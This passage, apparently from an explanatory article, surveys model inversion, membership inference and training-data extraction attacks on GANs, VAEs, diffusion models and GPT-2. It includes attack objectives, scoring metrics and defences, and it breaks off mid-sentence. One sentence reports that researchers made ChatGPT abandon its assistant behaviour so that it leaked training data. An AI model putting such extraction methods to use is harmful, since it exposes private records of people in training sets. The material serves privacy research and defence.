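# Model inversion attacks on generative models: recovering training data from generated samples and latent codes

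## Generative models, latent codes and the ways training data can leak

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of real records and produces new records of the same kind. A model trained on photographs of faces, for example, can produce images of people who do not exist. Many such models start from a latent code, a vector of numbers usually much shorter than the record, and a network called the generator or decoder turns that code into a sample. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, that owners of sensitive data tend to release only the model and assume its training data will not leak. Model inversion tries to recover that data, or a close likeness of it, from the trained model.

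AT&T Laboratories Cambridge published a dataset of 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people, ten of each. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained face-recognition systems on seven photographs of each person and held back the other three, which gave 280 training photographs and 120 held-out ones (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, 2015). Each photograph is a list of about 10,000 pixel values. Suppose somebody trains a generative model on the same 280 photographs. That is far too few for a good model, but the small numbers make the example easy to follow.

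### From a latent code to a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs two networks during training. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and outputs a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture $x$ and outputs a single number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is a real photograph. The objective is

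$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over real photographs, whose distribution is $p_{\text{data}}$, and it is high when $D$ gives them numbers near 1. The second is over random codes, and it is high when $D$ gives the generated pictures numbers near 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ to increase $V$ and updating $G$ to decrease it by making generated pictures harder to tell from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compared $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to the police. After training, the generator can make new faces without $D$.

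The generator never receives a training photograph as input. It learns only from gradients that pass through the discriminator, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, parts of the training data are not copied directly into its parameters. The training objective can still favor memorization, however. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the objective has one solution, in which the generator's distribution equals $p_{\text{data}}$ and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. But a real training run has no access to the distribution of all faces. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) write the first average in the objective as an average over the training set, which in the example means 280 photographs. Taken literally, this makes the perfect generator one that outputs only those 280 photographs.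 Actual GANs stay away from that point because of limited capacity and imperfect training, not because of the objective.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, works from real photographs more directly. An encoder takes a photograph $x$ and outputs, for each coordinate $j$ of the code, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The code is then $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is fresh random noise, and a decoder turns $z$ back into a picture. For each photograph, training maximises

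$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the encoder and the decoder. The distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ covers the codes that the encoder assigns to $x$, and $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to $x$ when it starts from $z$. The first term therefore rises as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the codes for $x$ stray from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, normally the standard bell curve in every coordinate, and in that case it works out as

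$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right).$$

This penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. It grows when the encoder places a photograph far from the centre or gives it a code with very little noise, so it limits how much information a code can carry about its photograph. The β-VAE, a variant, multiplies the penalty by a number β to strengthen or weaken it. To generate a new face, one draws $z$ from $p(z)$ and runs the decoder on it.

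Latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, splits the work into two stages. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder whose encoder shrinks each side of the picture by some factor. With a factor of 8, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions with a few numbers at each, and that grid is the latent code. One version adds a slight KL penalty. In the second stage a diffusion model learns to produce such codes. Training takes the code of a real picture, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy code $z_t$, where $t$ says how far the noising has gone, and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise by minimising

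$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2\right].$$

Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean code remains, which the decoder turns into a picture in one pass. Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many diffusion models, so the autoencoder and a diffusion model may have different training sets, and a photograph could leave traces in only one of them.

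### Model inversion began with classifiers

A classifier works in the opposite direction from a generative model. It takes a photograph and returns a label, such as one of 40 names, usually with a confidence score for each name. The first model inversion attack had a simpler target, a formula that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker tried every possible value of a patient's genetic marker and kept the one that best fitted the dose and the patient's other details. An image of 10,000 pixels has too many possible versions to try them all, so Fredrikson and colleagues used the confidence score to guide the search.

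The attacker picks a name, starts from a blank image $x$, and lowers the cost

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x),$$

where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that $x$ shows that person. At each step the attacker computes how the cost would change with each pixel and nudges all the pixels in the direction that lowers it, for up to 5,000 steps. Against the simplest of three classifiers this took 1.4 seconds on average. Fredrikson and colleagues then asked paid workers to match each recovered face to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not among them. The workers were right 75% of the time, where guessing would have scored just under 20%. The two more complex networks gave fainter or blurrier faces.

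The attack depends on a precise score. When the researchers rounded the score to the nearest 0.05, the search no longer found a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

Unlike a classifier, a generator takes a code and returns a face, with no name attached and no confidence score for an attacker to maximize. Sun and colleagues, who knew of no model inversion attack on generative models when they wrote, list this as a reason why attacks built on confidence scores do not transfer well to them. They note one exception, the discriminator of a GAN, which does return a score. But that score measures only whether a picture looks real, and there is no separate score for each of the 40 people. In the ideal case of Goodfellow and colleagues' proof, the score is ½ for every picture, so a search has no gradient to follow. The owner can also delete the discriminator after training.

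Some generators accept a label or a text prompt. If such a model learned faces by name, anyone can request an image of person 17 and receive a likeness without an attack, so the more interesting question is whether the model returns one of the seven training photographs.

### Four things an attacker might learn

Researchers at least sometimes distinguish between several outcomes, including *likeness* and *copy*. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of attack.

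The mildest leak is membership inference, in which the attacker already has a photograph and wants to know whether it was among the 280 training photographs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) posed this question for machine-learning models in general. Even a yes-or-no answer can do damage. If all 40 people were patients of one clinic, a yes reveals that the person in the photograph was a patient there.

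In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and infers the rest. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (Mehnaz, Li and Bertino, 2020) describes an attacker who knows the non-sensitive attributes and infers a sensitive one. For example, if each photograph came with an age and a diagnosis, the attacker would know the face and the age and infer the diagnosis. The warfarin attack was of this kind.

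The search against the face classifier returns the likeness of a class. Seven photographs share one name, and the search finds a single image that scores highly for that name. The image may resemble all seven without matching any of them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, accordingly define model inversion as the recovery of aggregate details of a class. Recent work suggests that this limit has little to do with how sharp the recovered faces are. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, attacked an undefended face classifier with modern methods, and a separate recognition network identified the right person in 88% of the reconstructions. When they shuffled the labels, so that the classifier could fit its training photographs only by memorizing them, the attack failed.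 It succeeded again on classifiers trained with more than 97% of each photograph's pixels hidden. A good likeness is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored any particular photograph.

Extraction means recovering a single training record almost exactly, such as one particular photograph of a person, with the same glasses and lighting. According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), extraction originally differed from inversion in requiring an exact match, but the difference has shrunk as researchers have relaxed their definitions of memorisation. Researchers still use these terms loosely. Wen and colleagues found no agreed definition of data reconstruction, and Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, apply "model inversion" to single samples, whole classes and distributions. It makes sense to keep "model inversion"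 as the broad term and "extraction" as the strict one.

### Generative model inversion usually means something else

A reader who searches for "generative model inversion" will mostly find attacks on classifiers. The name comes from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, who set out to improve on the blurry faces of the earlier search. Their attacker first trains a GAN on public photographs of other people. The attacker then searches its latent space, rather than the space of pixels, for the code that minimises

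$$-D(G(z)) - \lambda\log C(G(z)).$$

$C(G(z))$ is the target classifier's confidence that the generated face belongs to the chosen person, and $\lambda$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 100, is the weight given to that confidence relative to realism. Because every candidate comes from the generator, they all look more or less like faces. Zhang and colleagues reported that their attack improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the older attack on a state-of-the-art face recogniser.

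When an attacker uses a GAN to invert a classifier, the classifier is the model that leaks private photographs. The GAN is the attacker's tool and was not trained on them. In an attack on a generative model, the GAN was trained on the private photographs and is itself the model that leaks, and there may be no classifier involved.

The terms "GAN inversion" and "diffusion model inversion" are also confusing. They refer to image-processing techniques that start from a given image and look for a latent code, or a noise pattern, from which the model will reproduce it. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) discusses these techniques under the same heading as the extraction of training images from diffusion models and a method that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct images from gradients. Of these, only the extraction work tries to recover the diffusion model's own training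 data.

### What the attacker holds

How much an attacker can do depends on what the owner has released. Sun and colleagues classify attackers by whether they have only generated data, generated data and some access to latent codes, or the model's parameters. Access to the latent codes of particular records should be a separate category.

| The attacker holds | In the face example | What that allows |
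|---|---|---|
| Released samples only | A folder of 10,000 generated faces | Comparing the samples with known photographs and with each other |
| Queries with chosen latent codes | An interface that takes a code and returns a face | Adjusting a code, query by query, until the output approaches a target |
| The weights | The generator or decoder file, perhaps with the encoder or discriminator | Computing gradients, which makes the search over codes far more precise |
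| Latent codes of particular records | The code that the encoder gave to one photograph of person 17 | Decoding it |

The last row describes a different sort of leak. An app might encode a photograph on the user's phone and send only the code to a server. An attacker who intercepts the code and has the decoder can reconstruct the face in one pass. This works even if the person was not among the 40, because the code itself contains the information. An autoencoder that reconstructs faithfully is a compression scheme, and the attacker is decompressing a file. Wang and Luan treat the decoding of such internal representations as a separate family of attacks. Recovering a record from the weights is harder and more surprising, since the attacker has no code for the photograph and the content has to come from the model.

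To test whether the code carried the face or the model memorised it, one can remove the photograph from the training set, retrain the model and repeat the attack. If the attack still recovers the face, the code carried it; otherwise, the first model had memorised it, meaning that its weights retained something about that photograph beyond what the other 279 taught it. Wen and colleagues similarly define memorisation for classifiers as the change in a model's prediction on a record when that record is removed from training. The code and the weights can also both contribute, since a very short code might do little more than point to a face that the decoder then fills in from its weights.

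### Scoring a membership attack

A membership attack gives each photograph a score, which is higher for photographs more likely to be members. As an example, two hypothetical attacks each score 100 of the 280 training photographs (members) and 100 of the 120 held-out ones (non-members).

The first scores ten members above everything else and ranks the other 190 photographs at random. The second puts twenty non-members at the bottom and ranks the other 180 at random.

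The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The first attack has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The second attack is better by this measure, with an AUC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR, is a narrower measure. It is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag one non-member in 100. The first attack catches about 11 of the 100 members. The second catches about one, which is no better than chance. The second attack is good only at identifying photographs that were *not* in the training set, which poses little risk to a person worried about exposure.

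Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in a real attack that flags the images on which an image classifier makes the smallest errors. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. They argued for reporting true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1% or below, which takes far more than 100 non-members to measure.

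False positives matter so much because members are usually rare. If an attacker has 28,000 candidate photographs and 280 of them are members, an attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 28 members and wrongly flag about 277 non-members. The problem is worse for an attacker who uses membership inference as the second step of extraction, generating thousands of samples and keeping the ones that look like training data, because each false positive is then a fake record that the attacker mistakes for a real one.

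Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, trains many copies of the model, some with a given record and some without, and tests which group the target model resembles more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at very low false-positive rates among those that need only a model's outputs. But standard LiRA compares a classifier's confidence in the correct label, which a generator does not provide.

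## The 2021 survey that said no such attack existed

Attacks on generative models lagged behind attacks on classifiers. In a December 2021 survey, Sun and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "there have not been any model inversion attacks against DGMs, yet", where DGM stands for deep generative model. They used "model inversion" to mean an attack that reconstructs some or all of the training data from the model's output and some prior information.

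The sentence's scope depends on which models count as generative. Sun and colleagues built the survey around GANs and VAEs, which they call the most popular deep generative models. They put recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as text, among the "discriminative" models that sort data into classes, although the paper they cite for recurrent networks is about a language model. Near the end, however, they list text generation among the uses of deep generative models, so it is hard to tell whether they would have counted a program that writes text.

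The survey found only sixteen papers on attacks against GANs and VAEs: seven on evasion (feeding a model an input crafted to make it produce the wrong output), six on membership inference, two on poisoning (tampering with the training data or the training process) and one on copying a model. One of the six membership inference papers also covered attribute inference. The survey's main table crosses these five kinds of attack with the parts of a model, and it has no column for inversion.

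Sun and colleagues marked five cells in the table "TBD", meaning that the attack was possible but nobody had tried it. Two are for the discriminator of a GAN (attribute inference and copying), and three are for the encoder of a VAE (the same two, plus membership inference). Yet in their chapter on VAEs, they say it is almost impossible to breach privacy through the encoder's codes because the codes are so random. That argument seems too quick, because codes that have to support a sharp reconstruction can't contain much noise.

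Sun and colleagues also published the survey in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, and the sentence appears word for word in the issue dated April 2023. By then other researchers had extracted training images from diffusion models. But the journal received the manuscript in July 2021, accepted it on 21 November and put it online five days later. In both versions, the sentence describes the field as of 2021, and its appearance in a 2023 issue does not mean that anyone had rechecked it.

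Sun and colleagues qualified the claim, adding that several studies had looked at how one might carry out an inversion from generated samples or latent codes, though with more attention to the latent space itself. They cited two, both about making latent codes readable, so that a person can tell what each part of a code controls. Neither paper contains an attack, since neither includes an attacker or a check of whether an output matches a training record.

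### Finding the direction that adds glasses

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presents InterFaceGAN, a method for editing faces with GANs that other people have already trained, without changing the generator. The paper applies it to two face generators, PGGAN and StyleGAN. PGGAN turns a code of 512 random numbers into a face, but its training doesn't show which numbers make the face look old or add glasses.

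Shen and colleagues assumed that every yes-or-no attribute has a flat boundary in latent space, with the codes for faces with glasses on one side, say, and the codes for faces without them on the other. A vector $n$ of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary, describes it completely if the boundary passes through the centre. The product $n^Tz$ is then the distance from the code $z$ to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. They further assumed that the attribute's score $f$ for the generated face grows in proportion to that distance:

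$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^Tz.$$

If so, editing is easy. One replaces $z$ with $z+\alpha n$, and the score rises by $\lambda\alpha$.

To find $n$, they first trained a classifier on labelled celebrity photographs to score faces on five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored them all. For each attribute, they took the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups, to 70% of these codes, then tested the boundary on the remaining 6,000 and on the codes of the 480,000 faces with less extreme scores.

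| Attribute | Correct on the 6,000 clearest faces | Correct on 480,000 random faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The second column of results is more useful for reading a latent code that one did not choose, because the first leaves out middle-aged faces and half-smiles. Guessing would score about 50% on attributes that split evenly, so a flat boundary captures a good deal but far from everything.

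The attributes also overlap. If two directions were unrelated, the dot product of their vectors would be 0. Pose and smile each have a dot product close to 0 with every other attribute. But Shen and colleagues measured 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses, so a step towards "older" is also a step towards "male" and "wearing glasses". They traced this to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often.

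Their remedy is to subtract from the first direction whatever part of it lies along the second, which leaves

$$n_1-(n_1^Tn_2)\,n_2.$$

A made-up two-dimensional latent space shows the effect. Let the gender direction be $n_2=(1,0)$, with men on the positive side, and the age direction be $n_1=(0.6,0.8)$, with older people on the positive side. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The code $z=(-0.5,-1.0)$ has a signed distance of $0.6\times(-0.5)+0.8\times(-1.0)=-1.1$ from the age boundary and $-0.5$ from the gender boundary, so it produces an image of a young woman.

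To make her older, we add $2n_1=(1.2,1.6)$. The new code is $(0.7,0.6)$, and its age distance is $0.9$, as intended. But its gender distance has changed from $-0.5$ to $0.7$, so the generator produces an older man. The corrected direction is $(0.6,0.8)-0.6\times(1,0)=(0,0.8)$. Adding 3.125 times this vector to the original code gives $(-0.5,1.5)$. The age distance is again $0.9$, the gender distance is still $-0.5$, and the face is an older woman. This edit moves the code 2.5 units instead of 2.

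Large edits fail because the face no longer looks like the same person past a distance of about 5 from the boundary, although a random code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing that far out. StyleGAN has a second latent space, into which it maps every random code before drawing the face. Attributes are less mixed together in that space, and large edits work better. But where StyleGAN has learned to associate glasses with old age, subtracting the glasses direction from the "older" direction has almost no effect, because the two are already almost perpendicular.

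The experiment closest to a model inversion attack is at the end of the paper. Shen and colleagues edited photographs of real people, which first required finding a code for each one by GAN inversion. This worked poorly with PGGAN, whether they searched for the code directly or trained an encoder to predict it. The generator tended to return a Western face even when the person in the photograph was Asian. StyleGAN did much better when they searched for a separate code for each layer of the network. With either model, the person doing the editing supplies the photograph, so there is no hidden record to recover.

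### Tying one coordinate to one attribute

Shen and colleagues looked for readable directions in an already trained model. Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, instead changed how a VAE is trained so that a chosen coordinate of the code would track a chosen attribute. They used small pictures and short pieces of music, with attributes such as the thickness of a handwritten digit or the number of notes in a bar.

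Take a batch of $m$ training records. Record $i$ has the attribute value $a_i$, and $z_i^r$ is coordinate $r$ of its code. Pati and Lerch compare every pair of records and charge the model

$$L_{r,a}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\tanh\!\big(\delta\,(z_i^r-z_j^r)\big)-\operatorname{sgn}(a_i-a_j)\right|.$$

Here, sgn is 1 if record $i$ has more of the attribute than record $j$, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are equal, while tanh maps the difference between the two coordinates to a value between −1 and 1. The penalty is therefore small when the coordinates are in the same order as the attribute values.

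Suppose digit $i$ is thicker than digit $j$, so the target is 1, and set $\delta=1$. If the coordinate for $i$ is larger by 2, tanh gives 0.96 and the loss for the pair is 0.04. If it is larger by only 0.2, the loss is 0.80, and if it is smaller by 0.2, the loss is 1.20. With $\delta=10$, a gap of 0.2 in the right direction is enough to bring the loss down to 0.04, so $\delta$ sets how far apart the coordinates have to be. The target is the same whether digit $i$ is slightly thicker or much thicker, because it depends only on the order of the attribute values.

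Pati and Lerch add this penalty to the standard β-VAE loss once for each attribute, weighted by $\gamma$. On handwritten digits, $\gamma$ between 5 and 10 and $\delta$ between 1 and 10 gave the best balance between interpretable codes and faithful reconstruction.

They compared the result with a plain β-VAE on simple shapes, handwritten digits, Bach chorales and folk music, with ten training runs each. Their main measure, interpretability, scores how well a single coordinate predicts an attribute. On folk music it was about 0.99 for most attributes and 0.83 for rhythmic complexity. Rhythmic complexity probably scored lower because its correlation with the number of notes is about 0.89, which makes it hard to give each attribute its own coordinate. The method was clearly better than the β-VAE on four of their five measures, but it reconstructed the music somewhat less accurately, especially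 the Bach chorales, where there was less data.

Pati and Lerch also tested whether an edit changes the rest of the record. They took 10,000 digits that the model had not trained on, made 60 variants of each by varying the six attribute coordinates, and used a separate classifier to identify the digit in each variant. The variants remained the same digit far more often than the β-VAE's did. In music, the edits sometimes changed the key. The loss does not suit yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a face has glasses, so it complements the method of Shen and colleagues.

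The thickness of a digit isn't private information, but *Attri-VAE* (2022) applies the same loss to medical images, which are more sensitive.

### What an attacker could do with a readable code

Sun and colleagues did not explain how either paper would help with an inversion. There are two plausible ways.

The first is a smaller search. Suppose an attacker is looking for someone in the training set described as a smiling young woman without glasses, facing left. Each of the five boundaries splits the random codes roughly in half, so if the boundaries were all perpendicular, only about one code in 32 would fit the description. But the boundaries constrain only five directions in a 512-dimensional space.

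The boundaries are also unreliable. If their errors were independent, all five would classify a random face correctly with probability $0.903\times0.785\times0.753\times0.842\times0.801\approx0.36$. An attacker who searched only the 1/32 of the space selected by the boundaries would then exclude the right code almost two times out of three. An attacker who holds the generator's weights would gain even less from the boundaries, since gradients already give a good search direction across all 512 coordinates.

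The more serious use is guessing attributes from a leaked code. If a hospital encodes scans with a model like that of Pati and Lerch and the codes leak, anyone who knows which coordinate tracks which attribute can rank the patients by it without decoding an image. An ordinary β-VAE makes this harder. Pati and Lerch found that one coordinate often carries several attributes and sometimes decreases as an attribute increases, so someone has to analyse the latent space first, a step their loss makes unnecessary.

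Deleting the most revealing coordinate before sending the code might not help much. Pati and Lerch's method improved less on a measure that compares how much the best and second-best coordinates reveal about an attribute. They concluded that other coordinates still carry information about the same attributes.

In both cases the attacker starts with information about a particular person, either a description or a code. Finding readable directions does not let the attacker recover a record that the model has not memorised. Shen and colleagues fitted their directions to generated faces that a separate classifier had scored, and the procedure would work just as well on a generator that had memorised no photographs. Many of the faces along a direction also cannot be copies of training photographs. PGGAN could turn heads further than they were turned in most of its training photographs, and could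 add glasses to faces at will although few people in its training set wore them.

The directions do reveal something about the training set as a whole. Anyone who can measure the angle between the "male" and "glasses" directions learns that the two attributes tended to appear together in the photographs. An owner who wants to keep the dataset's make-up confidential may object, but the angle does not expose any one person in the dataset.

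### The same directions as a defence

In *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hu and Pang (2021) used the directions of Shen and colleagues to stop people from copying a GAN. An attacker can copy someone else's GAN by collecting its images and training a new GAN on them. This is usually called "model extraction", but it does not involve extracting records.

Hu and Pang scored the copies by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features that a neural network computes from them. A lower FID means the collections are more similar. Their main target was a PGGAN trained on the 202,599 celebrity photographs of the CelebA dataset. The PGGAN's own images had an FID of 3.40 when compared with those photographs. A copy trained on 50,000 of the PGGAN's images scored 4.93, and one trained on 90,000 scored 4.44. When the attacker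 also had 30% of the real photographs, the copy scored 3.78.

Hu and Pang describe trying to get close to the real photographs as stealing the training set's distribution, and warn that it can severely breach the set's privacy. This still falls well short of inversion, because a low FID means that the copy produces about the right mix of faces, not that any of them is a real photograph. In the most successful of these attacks, the attacker started with some 60,000 of the photographs.

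The defence relies on a copier needing a representative collection of images. The owner first finds boundaries for several attributes (12 in Hu and Pang's experiment). When a user submits a code, the service moves it along the attribute directions and returns the resulting images. A user who asked for a random sample of faces instead gets variations on a face, such as an older version, one with glasses and one with different hair. These images resemble each other more than random ones do, and their codes no longer follow the bell curve used to train the generator, so a GAN trained on them learns a distorted version of the original data distribution.

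This made the copies worse, and it kept working as the number of queries grew. Adding random noise to the images was at least as effective, but Hu and Pang pointed out that an attacker may be able to remove the noise. A simpler method, which returns images from points on a line between two of the user's codes, lost its effect with more queries. Honest users also receive the skewed samples.

Hu and Pang did not test the defence against anyone trying to recover a record. It might hinder such an attacker, because adjusting a code query by query requires the service to decode exactly the code it receives. It does not protect images that the owner has already released. Sun and colleagues list the technique among the feasible defences, so their survey includes the work of Shen and colleagues both as a step towards an attack and as part of a defence.

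### Text extracted from GPT-2 in 2020

A year before the survey, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2020). A language model estimates the probability of the next token, a word or a piece of a word, given the tokens before it. To generate text, it repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities and adds it to the text. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from web pages.

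The attack generates a lot of text, then picks out the passages that look memorised. Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 passages, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave GPT-2 an empty prompt. For the second, they made its choice of the first 20 or so tokens more random than usual, so the passages would begin in more varied ways. For the third, they started each passage with five to ten tokens from a web page.

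The second step is a membership inference attack. The obvious score is perplexity,

$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log f_\theta(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of ½, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A memorised passage should have a low perplexity. Unfortunately, so do the numbers from 1 to 100 and the same sentence over and over again. Of 100 passages that Carlini and colleagues picked by perplexity from the first set, only nine were memorised.

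They got much better results by looking for passages that GPT-2 predicted *unexpectedly* well. One score used zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text is easy both for GPT-2 to predict and for zlib to compress, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses poorly may have been memorized. Other scores compared GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller version, or with its own predictions for the same passage in lower case.

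Combining six scores with three sets of passages gave 18 versions of the attack. The researchers took 100 of the top 1,000 passages from each version, searched for them on the web, and had OpenAI compare them with the training data. Of these 1,800 passages, they confirmed 604 (33.5%) as memorised. In the best version, which combined prompts from web pages with the zlib score, 67 of the 100 passages were confirmed as memorised.

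Much of this was text that appears widely on the web, such as software licences and news headlines. But 46 passages named individuals who were not simply in the news, and 16 contained the contact details of private people. The random strings are better evidence of memorisation, since a model cannot predict them from general knowledge of English. One 87-character string appeared ten times in a single training document and nowhere else in the training data.

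GPT-2 had not overfitted in the usual sense, since its average error on training text was only about 10% lower than on other text. Carlini and colleagues still found a small number of training records on which its error was abnormally low. Many people had taken small average gaps to mean that a model memorises very little. Memorisation increased with repetition and model size. In one document that listed web addresses, the largest GPT-2 could reproduce every address that occurred 33 times or more, while the smallest reproduced none of them without extra hints.

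The 604 passages are a minimum, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples. The result also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of π when given "3.14159", but 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159".

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later extracted gigabytes of training data from a range of models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). These included ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to act as a helpful assistant and which resisted older methods. They found a way to make ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot, and it then emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate. By the end of that year, the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) listed extraction as one of the standard attacks on language models.

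This does not transfer directly to a GAN, because Carlini and colleagues' scores all depend on the probability that the model assigns to a given text, and a GAN does not provide a probability for its images. An attacker can still generate a million faces, but needs another way to identify which are copies of training images.

### Whether the sentence was true

By Sun and colleagues' own definition, recovering some of the training data from a model's output is model inversion, and Carlini and colleagues had already done this with GPT-2. The survey's claim that no such attack existed could be defended in two ways. One is to reserve "inversion" for blurry likenesses and call exact copies "extraction", as Carlini and colleagues did, but then the survey's definition is wrong and the survey has no name for the more dangerous attack. The other is to count only GANs and VAEs. This fits the survey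 better, and it would also exclude the plain autoencoders from which other researchers had recovered training images before 2021. The GPT-2 result was not obscure, since Hu and Pang, whose paper Sun and colleagues describe at length, cite it among related privacy attacks.

Later surveys report that inversion attacks on GANs have already been carried out. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues, February 2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the privacy and usefulness of GANs and VAEs. It treats "reconstruction" and "model inversion" as two names for one attack, traces that attack to Fredrikson and colleagues' work on face classifiers, and states that Li and colleagues carried it out against GANs for a face recognition system.

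That is all they say about it, and it is weak support. They do not report what Li and colleagues recovered or how closely it matched a training record. Because they mention face recognition, it is also unclear whether the GAN was the target or, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker's tool for inverting a classifier.

Another attack that Padariya and colleagues describe is a better counterexample. A GAN trained on a table of records will sometimes generate a row that is identical to a real one. In the "membership collision" attack, published in 2021 before the survey came out, Hu and colleagues (not the Hu of Hu and Pang) trained a model to predict which synthetic rows were likely to be real, and found that more frequent rows were more likely to collide. If recovering a GAN's training rows this way counts as model inversion, as it seems to under Sun and colleagues' definition, then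 the survey's sentence was already out of date even for GANs. It was most likely to hold for GANs that generate images, because a sample is much less likely to match a training record exactly there than in a table with a few columns.

Most of the attacks on image GANs that Sun and colleagues reviewed start with a record the attacker already has. The survey describes one of these as a way to recover the training set, but the attack only sorts photographs the attacker already has. The attacker starts with $n+m$ photographs, knows that $n$ of them were used in training, runs them all through the discriminator and keeps the $n$ with the highest scores.

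## Searching the latent space of GANs and VAEs for a known record

An owner who deletes the discriminator after training blocks that attack. An attacker who has the generator can still test how closely it can reproduce a particular photograph. The attacker takes a photograph $x$, searches for the code whose output looks most like it, and measures the distance that remains:

$$d(x)=\min_z L(x,G(z)),$$

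where $L$ is some measure of the difference between two pictures. If the generator has memorised $x$, some code should reproduce it almost exactly, so a small $d(x)$ is a sign that $x$ was in the training set.

*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption behind this, which is that the more likely the generator is to produce a record, the more likely that record was in the training set. This is reasonable if the generator overfits. A generator that had learned only what faces look like in general would reproduce an unseen photograph as well as a training one, so the distance could not be used to infer membership.

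### From released samples to the weights

An attacker who has only a folder of released samples can't search the latent space, and can only compare $x$ with each sample and keep the closest. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 samples for this comparison. For an attacker who can submit latent codes, they used Powell's method, which adjusts the code along one direction at a time and needs only the resulting images. For an attacker who has the weights, they followed the gradient for up to 1,000 steps, which finds closer matches than Powell's method with much less computation.

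Comparing pixels alone tended to produce blurry matches, so Chen and colleagues added a second distance, based on the features that a neural network computes from each picture. They also added a penalty on unusual codes,

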